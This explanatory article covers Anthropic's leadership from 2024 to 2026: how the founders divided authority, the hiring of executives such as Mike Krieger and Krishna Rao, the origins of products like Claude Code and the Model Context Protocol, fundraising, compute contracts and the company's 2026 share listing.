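# Product and commercial executives recruited into Anthropic's leadership

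## How Anthropic was run before it hired outside executives

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude family of language models. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in early 2021, and three years later they still held most of its senior positions. In May 2024 the company began recruiting senior managers from consumer and enterprise technology firms. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, joined to run product, and Krishna Rao, who had worked at Airbnb, to run finance. Paul Smith took charge of sales in 2025, and Rahul Patil joined from the payments company Stripe to lead engineering. Ami Vora, who had spent 15 years at Meta, succeeded Krieger in 2026.

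Anthropic in early 2024 is the natural starting point for judging how much authority passed to the hired managers and how much the founders kept.

### The seven founders

The founders have given slightly different reasons for leaving OpenAI. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei said that seven people had moved over together to make a "focused research bet". They wanted to train large models and do safety research on those same models, in a small group that agreed on the aim. Her brother Dario added that they had already been making this bet inside OpenAI, but had come to prefer an organisation that could make all its strategic decisions with the bet in mind. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) attributes the departure to disagreements over AI safety. Daniela Amodei prefers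 to say that they were "running towards something", as she told an audience at Stanford's business school in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published. Dario Amodei's explanation is the most relevant to the later hires, because by his account the founders left to control strategic decisions.

The table gives each founder's office in early 2024, as nearly as published accounts allow.

| Founder | Office | Earlier career |
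| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Baidu, Google, then vice president of research at OpenAI |
| Daniela Amodei | President | Congressional staff, Stripe, then vice president at OpenAI |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | Theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, research consultant to OpenAI |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief technology officer | OpenAI |
| Jack Clark | Head of policy | Technology journalist, then policy director at OpenAI |
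| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer (title from 2026) | Start-up engineer and co-founder, then head of research engineering at OpenAI |
| Christopher Olah | Head of interpretability research (title from 2026) | Google Brain, then OpenAI |

The last two entries are the least certain. Observer (2026) gave Brown and Olah those titles in a survey of the leadership that spring. (Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model.) A few months later, Mint's profile of the founders called Olah simply a member of the technical staff. Either man may have had a different title in 2024.

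There is firmer evidence for Kaplan's and McCandlish's roles in Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). The policy is the company's main safety policy and sets out the safeguards it requires before it trains or releases more capable models. McCandlish, one of the founders, spent the year to October 2024 as both chief technology officer and responsible scaling officer, the person who oversees the policy. Kaplan took over the safety post that October, so the two posts were already separate when a hired manager succeeded McCandlish as chief technology officer a year later.

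Sources differ on whether Ben Mann, who worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, is a founder of Anthropic. Journalists often call him one. Observer's 2026 survey describes eight people as co-founders, including Mann, but then states that "all seven" remain at the company. Anthropic counts seven, and "the founders" here means those seven. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing, refers to Dario and Daniela Amodei "together with our five other co-founders". Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, a running report on the filing, lists the same seven names as the table above. It adds that Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and that the company concedes in the prospectus that people often refer to him as a co-founder. He has no place in the company through which the founders vote. Daniela Amodei's recollection at Stanford is consistent with a count of seven. She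 said that seven people left OpenAI first and others followed shortly afterwards, and Mann was probably one of the others.

### Daniela Amodei and the division of work

A founder ran Anthropic's business before the company hired outside executives, so its later leadership did not divide simply into research founders and commercial managers, though some of the founders' own remarks suggest that it did. In the 2022 interview, Dario Amodei said that many of the founders were current or former physicists, and he contrasted their "empirical science mindset" with a more philosophical approach. That description fits him and Kaplan, but not the founder who ran the business.

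Daniela Amodei graduated in 2009, during a recession, with a degree in English literature. She worked first in international development and global health, including a fellowship in Uganda, then as a field worker on a congressional campaign, and then on Capitol Hill. She joined Stripe when it had about 40 people and stayed for almost six years, part of that time as a risk manager. In 2018 she moved to OpenAI. Mint lists her positions there as engineering manager and vice president of people, while Observer lists her as vice president of safety and policy, which may be the later title. At Stanford, she said she "certainly couldn't have trained GPT-2 or GPT-3", the language models that OpenAI built while she was there. She said she contributed by doing things the researchers did less well.

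Until 2018, Daniela Amodei's career was more like those of the managers Anthropic later hired than like her brother Dario's. One of those managers came from Stripe, her former employer.

She was not the only exception among the founders. Clark also studied English literature, and he reported on technology for The Register and Bloomberg before he joined OpenAI's strategy and communications team in 2016. Speaking at Stanford, Daniela Amodei described the other founders as all engineers or researchers, which overlooks Clark. Brown is an engineer, but he had built commercial products before he worked on AI models, as a founding engineer at the start-up MoPub and as co-founder and chief technology officer of another start-up, Grouper.

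Hinchliffe (2025), in *What to know about Anthropic cofounder Daniela Amodei*, wrote that Daniela Amodei concentrates on day-to-day operations and the commercial side, while her brother Dario sets vision, strategy, research and policy. The article was published in December 2025, well after the first outside appointments, so it cannot prove that they divided the work this way in early 2024. But both already held their present titles in a 2022 interview, and other descriptions of her job agree with Hinchliffe's. STVP, Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, introduced her as the manager of the senior leadership team. She told the magazine Fast Company, in an interview relayed by the trade site Cloud Wars, that she oversaw "the majority of day-to-day management of the company" and that senior leaders reported to her.

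The arrangement predates Anthropic, as both Amodeis had managed the other five founders at OpenAI. Daniela Amodei thinks most of the five had reported to each of them at some point, and she said the group therefore already knew how to give one another feedback. It also meant that scientists who founded the company with her were used to having her as a manager. Observer reported in late 2025 that McCandlish, by then chief architect, reported directly to her.

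By 2026 the division of management between Dario Amodei and his sister had become unusually sharp. AI Directory, citing press coverage of a Bloomberg interview, reported him as saying that he had one direct report, his chief of staff, and that the rest of the executive team reported to her. The account is second-hand, and nothing shows that the split was as complete two years earlier. Even if it was less complete, an executive hired to run product or finance joined a company where a founder already managed those areas full time, and would have to work under her or take over some of her responsibilities.

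A remark Dario Amodei made in 2022 helps to explain why he might accept a small managerial role. He said that many of the things an organisation does are "neutral as to the direction" it takes, and gave a computing cluster, a human resources operation and an office as examples. He described large models as a kind of infrastructure that is also close to neutral, and said the real choice is what people do on top of them to make them safe or unsafe. Someone who holds this view can hand engineering or personnel to a hired manager without feeling that he has given up control of the company's direction. It is less clear whether product and sales are neutral in this sense, since they determine who uses a model and for what, and he did not include them among his examples.

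### A company with a public purpose

The founders meant Anthropic to make money. At Stanford, Daniela Amodei recalled that it took them a while to find a legal form that made this clear and also committed them to doing it "the right way". They chose the public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company available in Delaware and other states. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, which directors of an ordinary corporation chiefly serve, with the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects and a public purpose written into its charter. In its prospectus, Anthropic gives its purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

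Anthropic's directors must balance competing interests, with no fixed ranking among them. A director could cite the charter to justify delaying a profitable product for safety, or releasing it because the revenue pays for safety research. The company's decisions therefore depend a good deal on who sits on the board and who runs the company day to day.

Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* dates the Trust to 2023. According to the 2026 prospectus, its main power is to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees do not manage daily operations, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the Trust influences a chief product officer or a head of sales through the board.

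### A small business with empty offices

In December 2023 Anthropic had roughly 300 employees, according to the technology news site The Information. By May 2026 it had around 3,000.

Its sales were even smaller relative to what followed. In a 2025 announcement of new international appointments, Anthropic put its run-rate revenue at $87 million at the start of 2024 and more than $5 billion by August 2025, over 57 times as much. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so at the start of 2024 customers were paying a little over $7 million a month. The announcement also said that Anthropic had had fewer than 1,000 business customers two years earlier. Amazon alone completed a $4 billion investment in March 2024. Investors were paying for most of what Anthropic did, so the company could postpone building a sales department for some time.

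Four executive roles matter for the appointments that followed. A chief product officer decides what products a company builds and how they are designed. A chief financial officer manages accounts, fundraising and financial planning. A chief commercial officer oversees sales, partnerships and customer relations. A chief technology officer's duties vary more between firms, but usually centre on engineering and the systems that keep products running. At Anthropic, since October 2025, the job has covered engineering, infrastructure and inference (running a trained model to answer users' requests), but not research on the models.

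In early 2024, McCandlish, a founder, was chief technology officer. Anthropic had no chief financial officer until it hired Rao, according to Zonebourse's *Anthropic embauche Krishna Rao, vétéran d'Airbnb, comme premier directeur financier* (May 2024). It had no chief commercial officer either, since it described Smith as its first when it announced its expansion in 2025. The closest thing to a predecessor for Krieger on the product side was Mann, whom Observer describes as the company's lead product engineer before 2026. Observer ties that engineering post to alignment (the effort to make a model act as its developers intend) and the reduction of harm. It is unclear how far Mann also chose what Anthropic would build.

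According to Cloud Wars, fundraising and training a model took up much of Anthropic's first year. By May 2024 the company had raised billions of dollars without a chief financial officer. Published accounts don't identify any founder as head of finance or sales, but they place the commercial side as a whole under Daniela Amodei. That makes her the person most likely to have been responsible for both, with staff under her whom the accounts don't name.

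If that is right, the early appointments affected the founders' position in different ways. Rao and Smith took titles that no founder had held, and whatever authority those titles carried came mostly from the president's portfolio. The chief technology officer's post is the clear case of one that passed from a founder to a hired manager, and that happened only in October 2025. Daniela Amodei does not seem to have been in a hurry to enlarge the company. She told Fortune in 2025 that among its leaders she had probably been "the most skeptical and scared of the rate at which we're growing".

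## Mike Krieger as chief product officer, 2024 to 2025

Anthropic announced on 15 May 2024 that Mike Krieger had joined as its first chief product officer. He was known mainly for Instagram, the photo-sharing app he founded with Kevin Systrom. They sold it to Facebook (now Meta) for $1 billion in 2012, and Krieger stayed as chief technology officer until 2018. Anthropic (2024) credited him with expanding Instagram's engineering team to over 450 people and helping the app reach more than a billion users.

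His next company, Artifact, did less well. Also started with Systrom, it made a news app that used machine learning to pick stories for each reader. They worked on it for about three years, but it was open to the public only in the last. In *Mike Krieger*, a June 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast, Krieger recalled that readers were fond of the app but rarely told their friends about it. He reckoned the team was putting in ten units of effort for every one it got back. The founders closed Artifact in early 2024, shortly before Anthropic hired Krieger, and sold the technology to Yahoo.

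### The job and the manager

Krieger took charge of product engineering, product management and product design. Anthropic said it wanted to expand its "suite of enterprise applications" and bring Claude to a wider audience. Krieger's earlier products, Instagram and Artifact, were not workplace products, but Dario Amodei said his background in intuitive products would be invaluable, "particularly in the workplace".

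In The Verge's *Anthropic’s Mike Krieger wants to build AI products that are worth the hype* (2024), Krieger said he had wanted something close to founding a company without starting one from nothing. Joel Lewenstein, Anthropic's head of design and a friend from Stanford, told him the company was looking for a chief product officer. He first met with Daniela Amodei, the president, who told him he felt like "the eighth cofounder that we never had", the one for product. Krieger suspected she might be trying to sell him the job and didn't imagine he was really joining as a founder, but she evidently saw a gap in the founding team. He told Lenny's Podcast that her brother, Dario Amodei, would often say he knew nothing about product and then offer an intuition that was usually good.

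Krieger probably reported to Daniela Amodei, though Anthropic did not name his manager when it announced his appointment. She has said that senior leaders reported to her, and Krieger told Alex Heath in Sources' *Anthropic's hunt to find the next Claude Code* that she was the founder he went to in autumn 2025 when he wanted to leave. Dario Amodei also took part in at least one important product launch, so Krieger may have answered to both in practice.

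### A small product team

Anthropic had few products in May 2024. People could talk to Claude on the web, and an iPhone app had just come out. Developers could build Claude into their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The company had also introduced a business plan earlier that month, at $30 per user per month, Kachwala reported in *Anthropic taps Instagram co-founder as product chief*.

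The team behind these products was also new. It had five engineers when Dianne Penn joined in 2023 as the first technical product manager, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic’s first technical PM on token maxing, the jagged edge*. Krieger told Heath that product and engineering had about 30 people when he arrived. By late summer 2024 he counted just over 100 in product, out of more than 700 employees, though the figures of 30 and 100 may not cover the same groups. He compared Anthropic to a crab with one very big claw, research, and a small one, product.

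Krieger hoped to keep the product organisation fairly small. Instagram had 500 engineers when he left, and he thought they were almost certainly no more productive than 250 had been. At Anthropic he wanted to use Claude to make existing staff more effective instead of doubling the team. He did not manage to keep the organisation small, and it had several hundred people by autumn 2025.

Krieger told The Verge that his organisation covered the Claude apps, developer products, and a small experimental team called Labs. He said a separate team between product and research handled inference, and the researchers who designed and trained the models had their own organisation, which included much of the safety work.

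### Planned products and experiments

The table gives the main releases whose origins are reasonably clear.

| Product | Release | How it began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Golden Gate Claude | May 2024 | A colleague's remark about a research paper |
| Prompt caching | August 2024 | Part of a plan to bring more customer data into the models |
| Claude for Enterprise | September 2024 | Planned for large companies |
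| Computer use | October 2024 | Labs project |
| Model Context Protocol | November 2024 | Two engineers' idea |
| Claude Code | February 2025 | One engineer's prototype |
| Skills | October 2025 | Labs project |

Claude for Enterprise was the most conventional of these. It added single sign-on, audit logs and data management tools. Krieger admitted these were "unexciting acronyms", but large companies need them before they let staff use a product widely. Prompt caching let developers keep a large body of material ready for the model, which could then draw on it about ten times faster than before. Krieger presented both as parts of a plan for the rest of 2024, so he can fairly be said to have directed them.

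In Krieger's second week, researchers published a paper on the inner workings of Claude. They had found a feature that, when amplified, made the model identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone suggested on Slack that Anthropic release this version, and about 24 hours later, after safety tests, staff put it online as Golden Gate Claude. They withdrew it after roughly two days. It was more a joke than a product, but it shows how quickly a research result could reach the public.

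Labs was an attempt to make that happen more often. Krieger wanted designers and engineers to start prototyping while the research was still under way, and he said that Anthropic set up the team right after he joined. Transcripts Wiki's *Benjamin Mann* describes Ben Mann as a co-founder of Anthropic and credits him with starting the team. The two accounts are consistent if Mann started it inside the organisation that Krieger ran.

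### Claude Code

Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software on a programmer's instructions, became the best-known product of Krieger's tenure. Boris Cherny, an engineer who had worked at Meta, joined Labs in September 2024 and built it without being told to. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he said that he wanted to learn how Anthropic's API worked and spent a couple of days on the simplest program he could make. It ran in a terminal, the plain text window where programmers type commands, so that he wouldn't have to design an interface.

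The first version could not read files, Cherny told The Pragmatic Engineer. It could tell him what song he was listening to, because Claude wrote a short script that queried his music player. This surprised Cherny, who would not have thought to write code to answer the question. He gave the prototype to his team two days later, and by the next morning a colleague was using it to write software, according to Stellar Moments. Cherny released a proper version inside the company after a couple of months, and a fifth of Anthropic's engineers used it on the first day.

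The founders then had to consider whether to sell Claude Code. At a launch review in November or December 2024, Dario Amodei saw the steep rise in internal use and asked whether Cherny was forcing engineers to adopt the tool. Staff had also debated whether to release it, and a company that builds models for other software firms might reasonably hesitate to share a tool its own engineers liked so much. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. Less than a year later, the company said in *Introducing Labs* that it had become a billion-dollar product within six months.

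Cherny told Platformer that Anthropic knew it wanted a coding product, because one would help it build better coding models and study safety. The company already had an internal research project called Clide, a slow program that took about a minute to start and that Cherny regards as a predecessor of Claude Code. But nobody had planned the form Claude Code took, in which the user talks to a terminal and has no text editor. When Every's *Transcript* asked about this design, Cherny said the product was "not intentional at all".

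Krieger told Lenny's Podcast that Cherny had started the project from scratch. That account leaves out Clide, but it is unusually modest for the executive in charge of product. Krieger added that he had once thought he mainly needed more staff, and had underestimated how much one or two strong engineers could shape product strategy. His own contribution was mostly to run an organisation in which an engineer could try something odd and get help from designers and product managers once it worked. The surviving accounts of the launch review mention a founder's questions but no decision by Krieger.

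### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. For example, an assistant that supports it can search a company's files or read its Slack messages. David Soria Parra, an engineer who worked on tools for Anthropic's own programmers, had the idea in July 2024, a few months after he joined. He explained in Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* that he had grown tired of copying material by hand between the Claude desktop app and his code editor, each of which could do things the other couldn't.

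He saw that the problem was more general. If every application needs its own connector to every service, five applications and 20 services need 100 connectors. With a shared protocol, developers only have to add support once to each application and each service, or 25 times in total. Programmers had already used a standard like this to make code editors work with many programming languages, and Soria Parra knew it well.

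He took the idea to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, and they started building almost immediately. Much of the early work was dull because they had to write the same basic software in several programming languages. About a month before the launch, employees at an internal hackathon began connecting Claude to various things, including a 3D printer, and their enthusiasm helped the release along. Anthropic announced MCP on 25 November 2024. By April 2025, OpenAI and Google had said they would support it.

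The creators said MCP was "not part of a big strategy". Krieger also credited the two engineers, but he described a more commercial problem. His staff had been starting from scratch each time they built an integration for Claude. Anthropic was a challenger with fewer users than OpenAI, so outside developers had little reason to build integrations for Claude alone. They might do so for a standard that also worked with ChatGPT and Gemini, and Claude would benefit along with its rivals. This is a good reason to give a protocol away, and it may well explain why Anthropic backed the project, though not how the project started.

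It is also doubtful whether MCP began in Labs, although Krieger, Cherny and Anthropic have all since counted it among the team's products. Soria Parra had the idea while working on internal tools, and Labs may have adopted it soon afterwards. The company later described a deliberate method for finding new products, but its engineers describe a less orderly process.

### Product managers and model training

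Krieger tried to involve product staff before models were finished. His position would have been fairly weak if his staff had only packaged what researchers handed over. In 2024, product managers assigned to research at Anthropic passed on customer feedback, for example that a model was good at some uses of Python but poor at working on its own.

By June 2025, product staff were also taking part in discussions about post-training, Krieger told Lenny's Podcast. In this later stage, a company shapes the skills and behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. His example was Artifacts, a feature that lets Claude produce documents and small working programs beside a conversation. For Claude 4, Anthropic paired product staff with a team that trained the model in specific skills, and together they changed both the feature and Claude's ability to use it. Krieger argued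 that Anthropic should concentrate on products like this because outside firms that only rent the model can't make them.

The summary in Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic’s CPO on what comes next* credits Krieger with moving almost all product resources into research teams and with a tenfold gain in value. But when asked about the practice in the interview, he said only that more of his staff were working this way and that he had become much more convinced of the approach.

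Krieger had a say in some choices about the models. In 2024 he described to The Verge a tense meeting about the next generation of models, where staff faced a trade-off between making a model excellent at one thing and only decent at another. He wanted everyone involved to sign a short document recording the choice, how they would know whether it was right, and when they would revisit it. His account is the best evidence that he could influence training. He did not say who had the final word, and there is no sign that he could overrule the researchers on a model's design or size.

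Safety work also limited how fast Krieger could release products. He had learned at Instagram to launch early, and he was keen to let people publish their Artifacts on the web. Anthropic delayed the feature by a week and a half while staff worked out how to handle reports of harmful content and remove it. New models took longer because the company had to complete the checks in its Responsible Scaling Policy before releasing them. Krieger said he valued this and that his colleagues did not see the checks as an obstacle. He was unlikely to complain when speaking publicly as an Anthropic executive, but he brought up the delay himself and described his own impatience.

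Krieger's influence on working habits is easier to see. He found Anthropic a careful company. Employees settled most questions by writing documents, and sometimes they wrote one about a missing feature that nobody then built. He pushed product teams to make prototypes and test them on users sooner. After a year, he thought he had made some changes too slowly, including a reorganisation of his own department.

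### Consumers and businesses

Many people assumed that Anthropic had hired Krieger, an Instagram founder, to build a mass-market rival to ChatGPT. He told Lenny's Podcast that "everybody expected" him to pursue consumers very hard. His career and the newly released iPhone app made that a reasonable guess, and Anthropic wanted a wider audience for Claude.

But the company was already selling to businesses before he arrived, and its announcement mentioned enterprise applications and the workplace. Cherny also remembered enterprise, coding and safety as long-standing interests of Anthropic, which suggests that the company as a whole had set the direction. Krieger seems to have agreed with that direction more than he created it.

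Krieger had limited consumer ambitions for Anthropic from his first months in the job, rather than lowering them only after ChatGPT had won. In an interview with The Verge from that time, he said that Anthropic should be "close to your work", and that an independent company would struggle to replace the assistant built into a phone. He had no near-term plan for a search product, though he believed that somebody could build a very large consumer business with AI.

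In June 2025 Krieger said that consumer success was "lightning in a bottle" and that it would be unwise to build a whole strategy around trying to catch it. He was drawing on his own career, in which Instagram had succeeded with consumers and Artifact had not. He had spent much of his first year talking to banks, insurers and other companies that used the API, and later to start-ups. He now wanted to concentrate on "builders", by which he meant programmers and also people like a member of Anthropic's legal team who had made software for his family. In October 2025 he said that many firms had first adopted AI from fear of missing out, without defining what success would be (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

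Krieger brought Anthropic experience of managing a fast-growing product team, a preference for quick releases, and enough standing to attract engineers who might otherwise have started companies. He did not bring a consumer strategy, despite his background in consumer products. Managing became a burden to him as the organisation grew. By autumn 2025 it had several hundred people, and he felt he had drifted out of what his coach called his "zone of competence". He considered leaving to found another company, but stayed and moved to Labs in January 2026, when Ami Vora took over the product organisation.

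## Krishna Rao as chief financial officer, from 2024 to the share listing

Anthropic announced on 21 May 2024 that Krishna Rao had joined as its first chief financial officer, six days after it announced Krieger's hiring. Rao had signed his offer letter on 2 March and become CFO in April, according to Financial Express' *Meet Krishna Rao* (2026).

Anthropic (2024) said that Rao would shape its financial strategy and operations as it sold more to businesses and expanded abroad. Daniela Amodei, the founder in charge of the business side and probably his manager, praised his experience in "capital allocation" and in managing fast-growing companies. Neither she nor Rao mentioned computing capacity in the announcement, though it took up 30% to 40% of his time two years later.

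### From consulting to Airbnb

Rao studied economics at Harvard, then spent three years as a consultant at Bain & Company in San Francisco and New Delhi. He earned a law degree at Yale before joining the investment firm Blackstone in 2011, where he bought stakes in retail, consumer and financial technology companies. He later told Yale Law School that he had left consulting because he wanted to be "held accountable for key decisions".

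He moved to Airbnb in October 2015 as director of financial planning and analysis, the work of preparing a company's budgets and forecasts. His main job there, from 2018 to 2021 by Zonebourse's dates, was global head of corporate and business development, in charge of acquisitions, investments and partnerships. He was never Airbnb's chief financial officer, though some press accounts blur his two posts. The Information's description of him as "a former Airbnb finance executive" is fair for his first years there but could suggest that he ran the company's finances.

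Rao's work at Anthropic has had a lot in common with his job at Airbnb, where he helped raise more than $10 billion in shares and debt, including emergency money during the pandemic and money from the company's listing in December 2020. He dealt with leading investors, which was unusual for someone in corporate development, according to Mint's *Who is Krishna Rao?*, which draws on a Bloomberg profile. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that Goldman Sachs bankers thought of him as the "killer in the room" who could answer any question about the listing.

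Rao then became the first chief financial officer of Cedar, a healthcare payments company, where he also oversaw the legal department. In 2023 he took the same post at Fanatics Commerce, which sells sports merchandise online. He had therefore built a finance department from scratch before, but he had never worked in AI. Tom Brown, the founder responsible for Anthropic's computing, introduced him to it on a long walk around San Francisco. Rao later admitted that parts of the conversation had "sounded like science fiction" (Das, 2026, *Anthropic CFO Krishna Rao briefly turns billionaire after blockbuster IPO*).

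### Raising money

Raising money for Anthropic was difficult in early 2024. The company had run-rate revenue of about $250 million, and the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares while the company looked for new investors. *The Cone of Uncertainty* (2026), a set of notes on Rao's interview with the podcast Invest Like the Best, reports that investors questioned whether a company with a safety mission could build a real business and asked where its sales force was. Rao had doubts too. When he heard that Dario Amodei was aiming for $1 billion of run-rate revenue, he asked "in what year?" Anthropic reached that figure around the end of 2024.

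The next round, Series E, was also difficult. Its first stage closed on the day investors were absorbing the news about DeepSeek, a Chinese rival. Anthropic still raised $3.5 billion in early 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). By that summer, demand was strong enough that the company doubled its $5 billion fundraising target, and it eventually raised $13 billion.

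The table gives the main rounds since Rao's arrival, with the share listing for comparison. Each valuation includes the new money.

| Round | Date | Raised by Anthropic | Valuation | Run-rate revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series E | Early 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | About $1 billion |
| Series F | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Over $5 billion |
| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | About $9 billion in January |
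| Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Over $47 billion |
| Share listing | November 2026 | $79.4 billion | About $1.5 trillion | $81 billion at the end of October |

Reuters' *Anthropic valued at $183 billion after $13 billion fundraise led by ICONIQ* (2025) is the source for Series F, and the terms of Series H come from the company's own publication (Anthropic, 2026). The $380 billion for Series G is the least well sourced figure because it comes from an unsigned *Private Company Research Note*. The valuation at the listing includes all stock options and share awards, and was about $1.1 trillion without them.

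While Rao was finance chief, Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in early 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. Revenue grew even faster, so it more than accounts for the rise: investors valued the company at about 61 times its run-rate revenue at the start of that period and about 21 times at the end. Rao attributes the revenue growth mainly to better models. He said in the interview that Dario Amodei had predicted revenue better than he had, because Amodei had always expected it to grow exponentially.

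Rao's own contribution is clearer in how much money he raised and in the range of investors he brought in, who came from several regions, including the Middle East. In May 2026 he said that Anthropic had raised $75 billion since he joined and expected about $50 billion more from Amazon and Google, according to *Krishna Rao* (2026), a summary of the same interview. Series E, F and G add up to only $46.5 billion, so the $75 billion must include other money, presumably some of it from Amazon and Google. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that the total raised since Anthropic's founding had reached $141.1 billion by the end of June.

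Rao said the company had raised this money mainly so that it could commit to buying computing capacity, not to cover operating losses.

### Buying computing capacity

In the AI industry, "compute" means processing capacity: chips and the data centres and electricity they need. Anthropic uses it to develop models, serve customers, and run Claude for its own employees. In the podcast interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Rao called decisions about how much to buy some of the hardest in the company. "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business," he said. If Anthropic buys too little, it can't serve its customers and its models fall behind.

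Anthropic has to order computing capacity long before it knows how much it will need, because no supplier can deliver a gigawatt within a week. Small differences in growth also compound quickly. A business that grows 10% a month is about ten times as large after two years, while one that grows 15% a month is nearly 29 times as large. Rao's team therefore considers a range of outcomes over one to two years, which he calls a "cone of uncertainty". For each outcome, the team works out how much capacity Anthropic would need to keep its models competitive and serve its customers.

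Anthropic can make some mistakes less costly by using its computing capacity flexibly. It runs Claude on Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and can move work between them using software its engineers spent years writing. Rao also tries to build flexibility into the contracts.

Financial Express' *Meet Krishna Rao, the Anthropic CFO* describes Anthropic's deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for five gigawatts of TPUs, starting in 2027, and another with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of Trainium. The Amazon contract is worth more than $100 billion over ten years, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. InterCapital also lists up to $45 billion for SpaceX's data centres through May 2029. Rao said the SpaceX capacity was for the near term.

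Several of these suppliers also finance Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that contracts attached to the prospectus include an arrangement with Broadcom that took effect on 31 March 2026. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes a quarterly fee. Broadcom will accept notes, a form of debt, instead of cash, up to a total of $42 billion. The notes normally carry interest of 9% a year, which Broadcom adds to the amount owed each quarter. A billion dollars of rent deferred in this way grows to about $1.09 billion after one year and $1.19 billion after two. The rate rises to 13% on notes issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period".

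Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, which the company blacked out in the published contract. Amazon's funding also depends on milestones, and Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%.

These arrangements let Anthropic get chips before it has earned the money to pay for them, from companies that gain if it succeeds. The drawback is that if sales disappointed, Anthropic would have less revenue to pay for capacity, and Google could withhold money at the same time. An ordinary bank loan would not have this weakness, though it is hard to imagine a bank lending on this scale to a company whose revenue was $386 million in 2024.

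### The listing

By December 2025, Anthropic had reportedly engaged a law firm to prepare for a listing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). On 1 June 2026, four days after announcing Series H, the company sent a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Confidential filing lets the regulator review a company's disclosures before the public sees them. Anthropic said the filing gave it "the option to go public" and that it had not set a price or number of shares. Estrada (2026), in *Anthropic’s CFO Krishna Rao is steering one of the most anticipated IPOs*, described Rao as leading the effort.

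Anthropic published the prospectus, which Rao and other executives signed, on 26 October. A week later it added its third-quarter results. On 10 November it offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and its executives then presented the business to investors. At one meeting, at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York, the bank's head of wealth management introduced Rao as the "CFO extraordinaire".

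Demand was several times the number of shares on offer. On 18 November Anthropic set the price at $83, above its own price range, and increased the sale to 980 million shares. Anthropic sold more than 956 million of these for about $79.4 billion and existing shareholders sold the rest, bringing the total to $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). This broke the record for an initial offering, set in June when SpaceX raised $75 billion.

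Suppliers also bought shares, in a separate private sale. The Tech Portal reported that AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion worth. HeadTopics reported in *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* that the memory maker Micron also took part and that these buyers paid the same price as the public.

The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Anthropic would have received roughly $13.6 billion more if it had sold its shares at the closing price, but nobody could have known that price in advance, and some investors had cooled on the company that autumn. In early October there had been talk of a $2 trillion valuation, about a third more than Anthropic achieved.

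### The bill for compute

The amended prospectus shows why Anthropic wanted so much cash. By 30 September the company had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months and roughly $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. The last payments are due in 2045. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gave a lower figure of $417 billion from the first public filing, but that covered only leases.

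Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. The commitments are 27 times as large, but the payments stretch over 19 years, so it is fairer to compare the next year's payments with a year of revenue. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion. If it earned the same in each of the next four quarters, it would take in $67.8 billion, about $2 billion less than the computing payments due over that period, and it would also have to pay salaries and other costs.

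So Anthropic has to grow, although it is in no immediate danger. Its run-rate revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October. At the end of September, before the listing, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice the year's computing payments. Its reported net loss of $104 billion for the nine months is a poor guide to its position, because $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to its financing agreements, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*.

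The payments get larger after the first year. If $69.8 billion of the $447.5 billion falls due by September 2027, about $378 billion remains for the 39 months to the end of 2030. That is around $116 billion a year, or 1.7 times what Anthropic would earn in a year at the third-quarter rate. Rao and the founders have bet that Anthropic will be much larger by then.

If Anthropic held back a new model for six months in 2028 because it had done badly in safety tests, about $58 billion of payments would fall due in the meantime, assuming they were spread evenly. Customers would keep paying for older models, but the company might lose some of the growth it needed to meet later payments. With a large cash reserve, it could probably afford one such delay. Several delays, or one that lasted two years, might force it to raise more money or renegotiate its contracts. The contracts it had signed years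 earlier would give anyone inside the company who wanted to release the model a strong financial argument.

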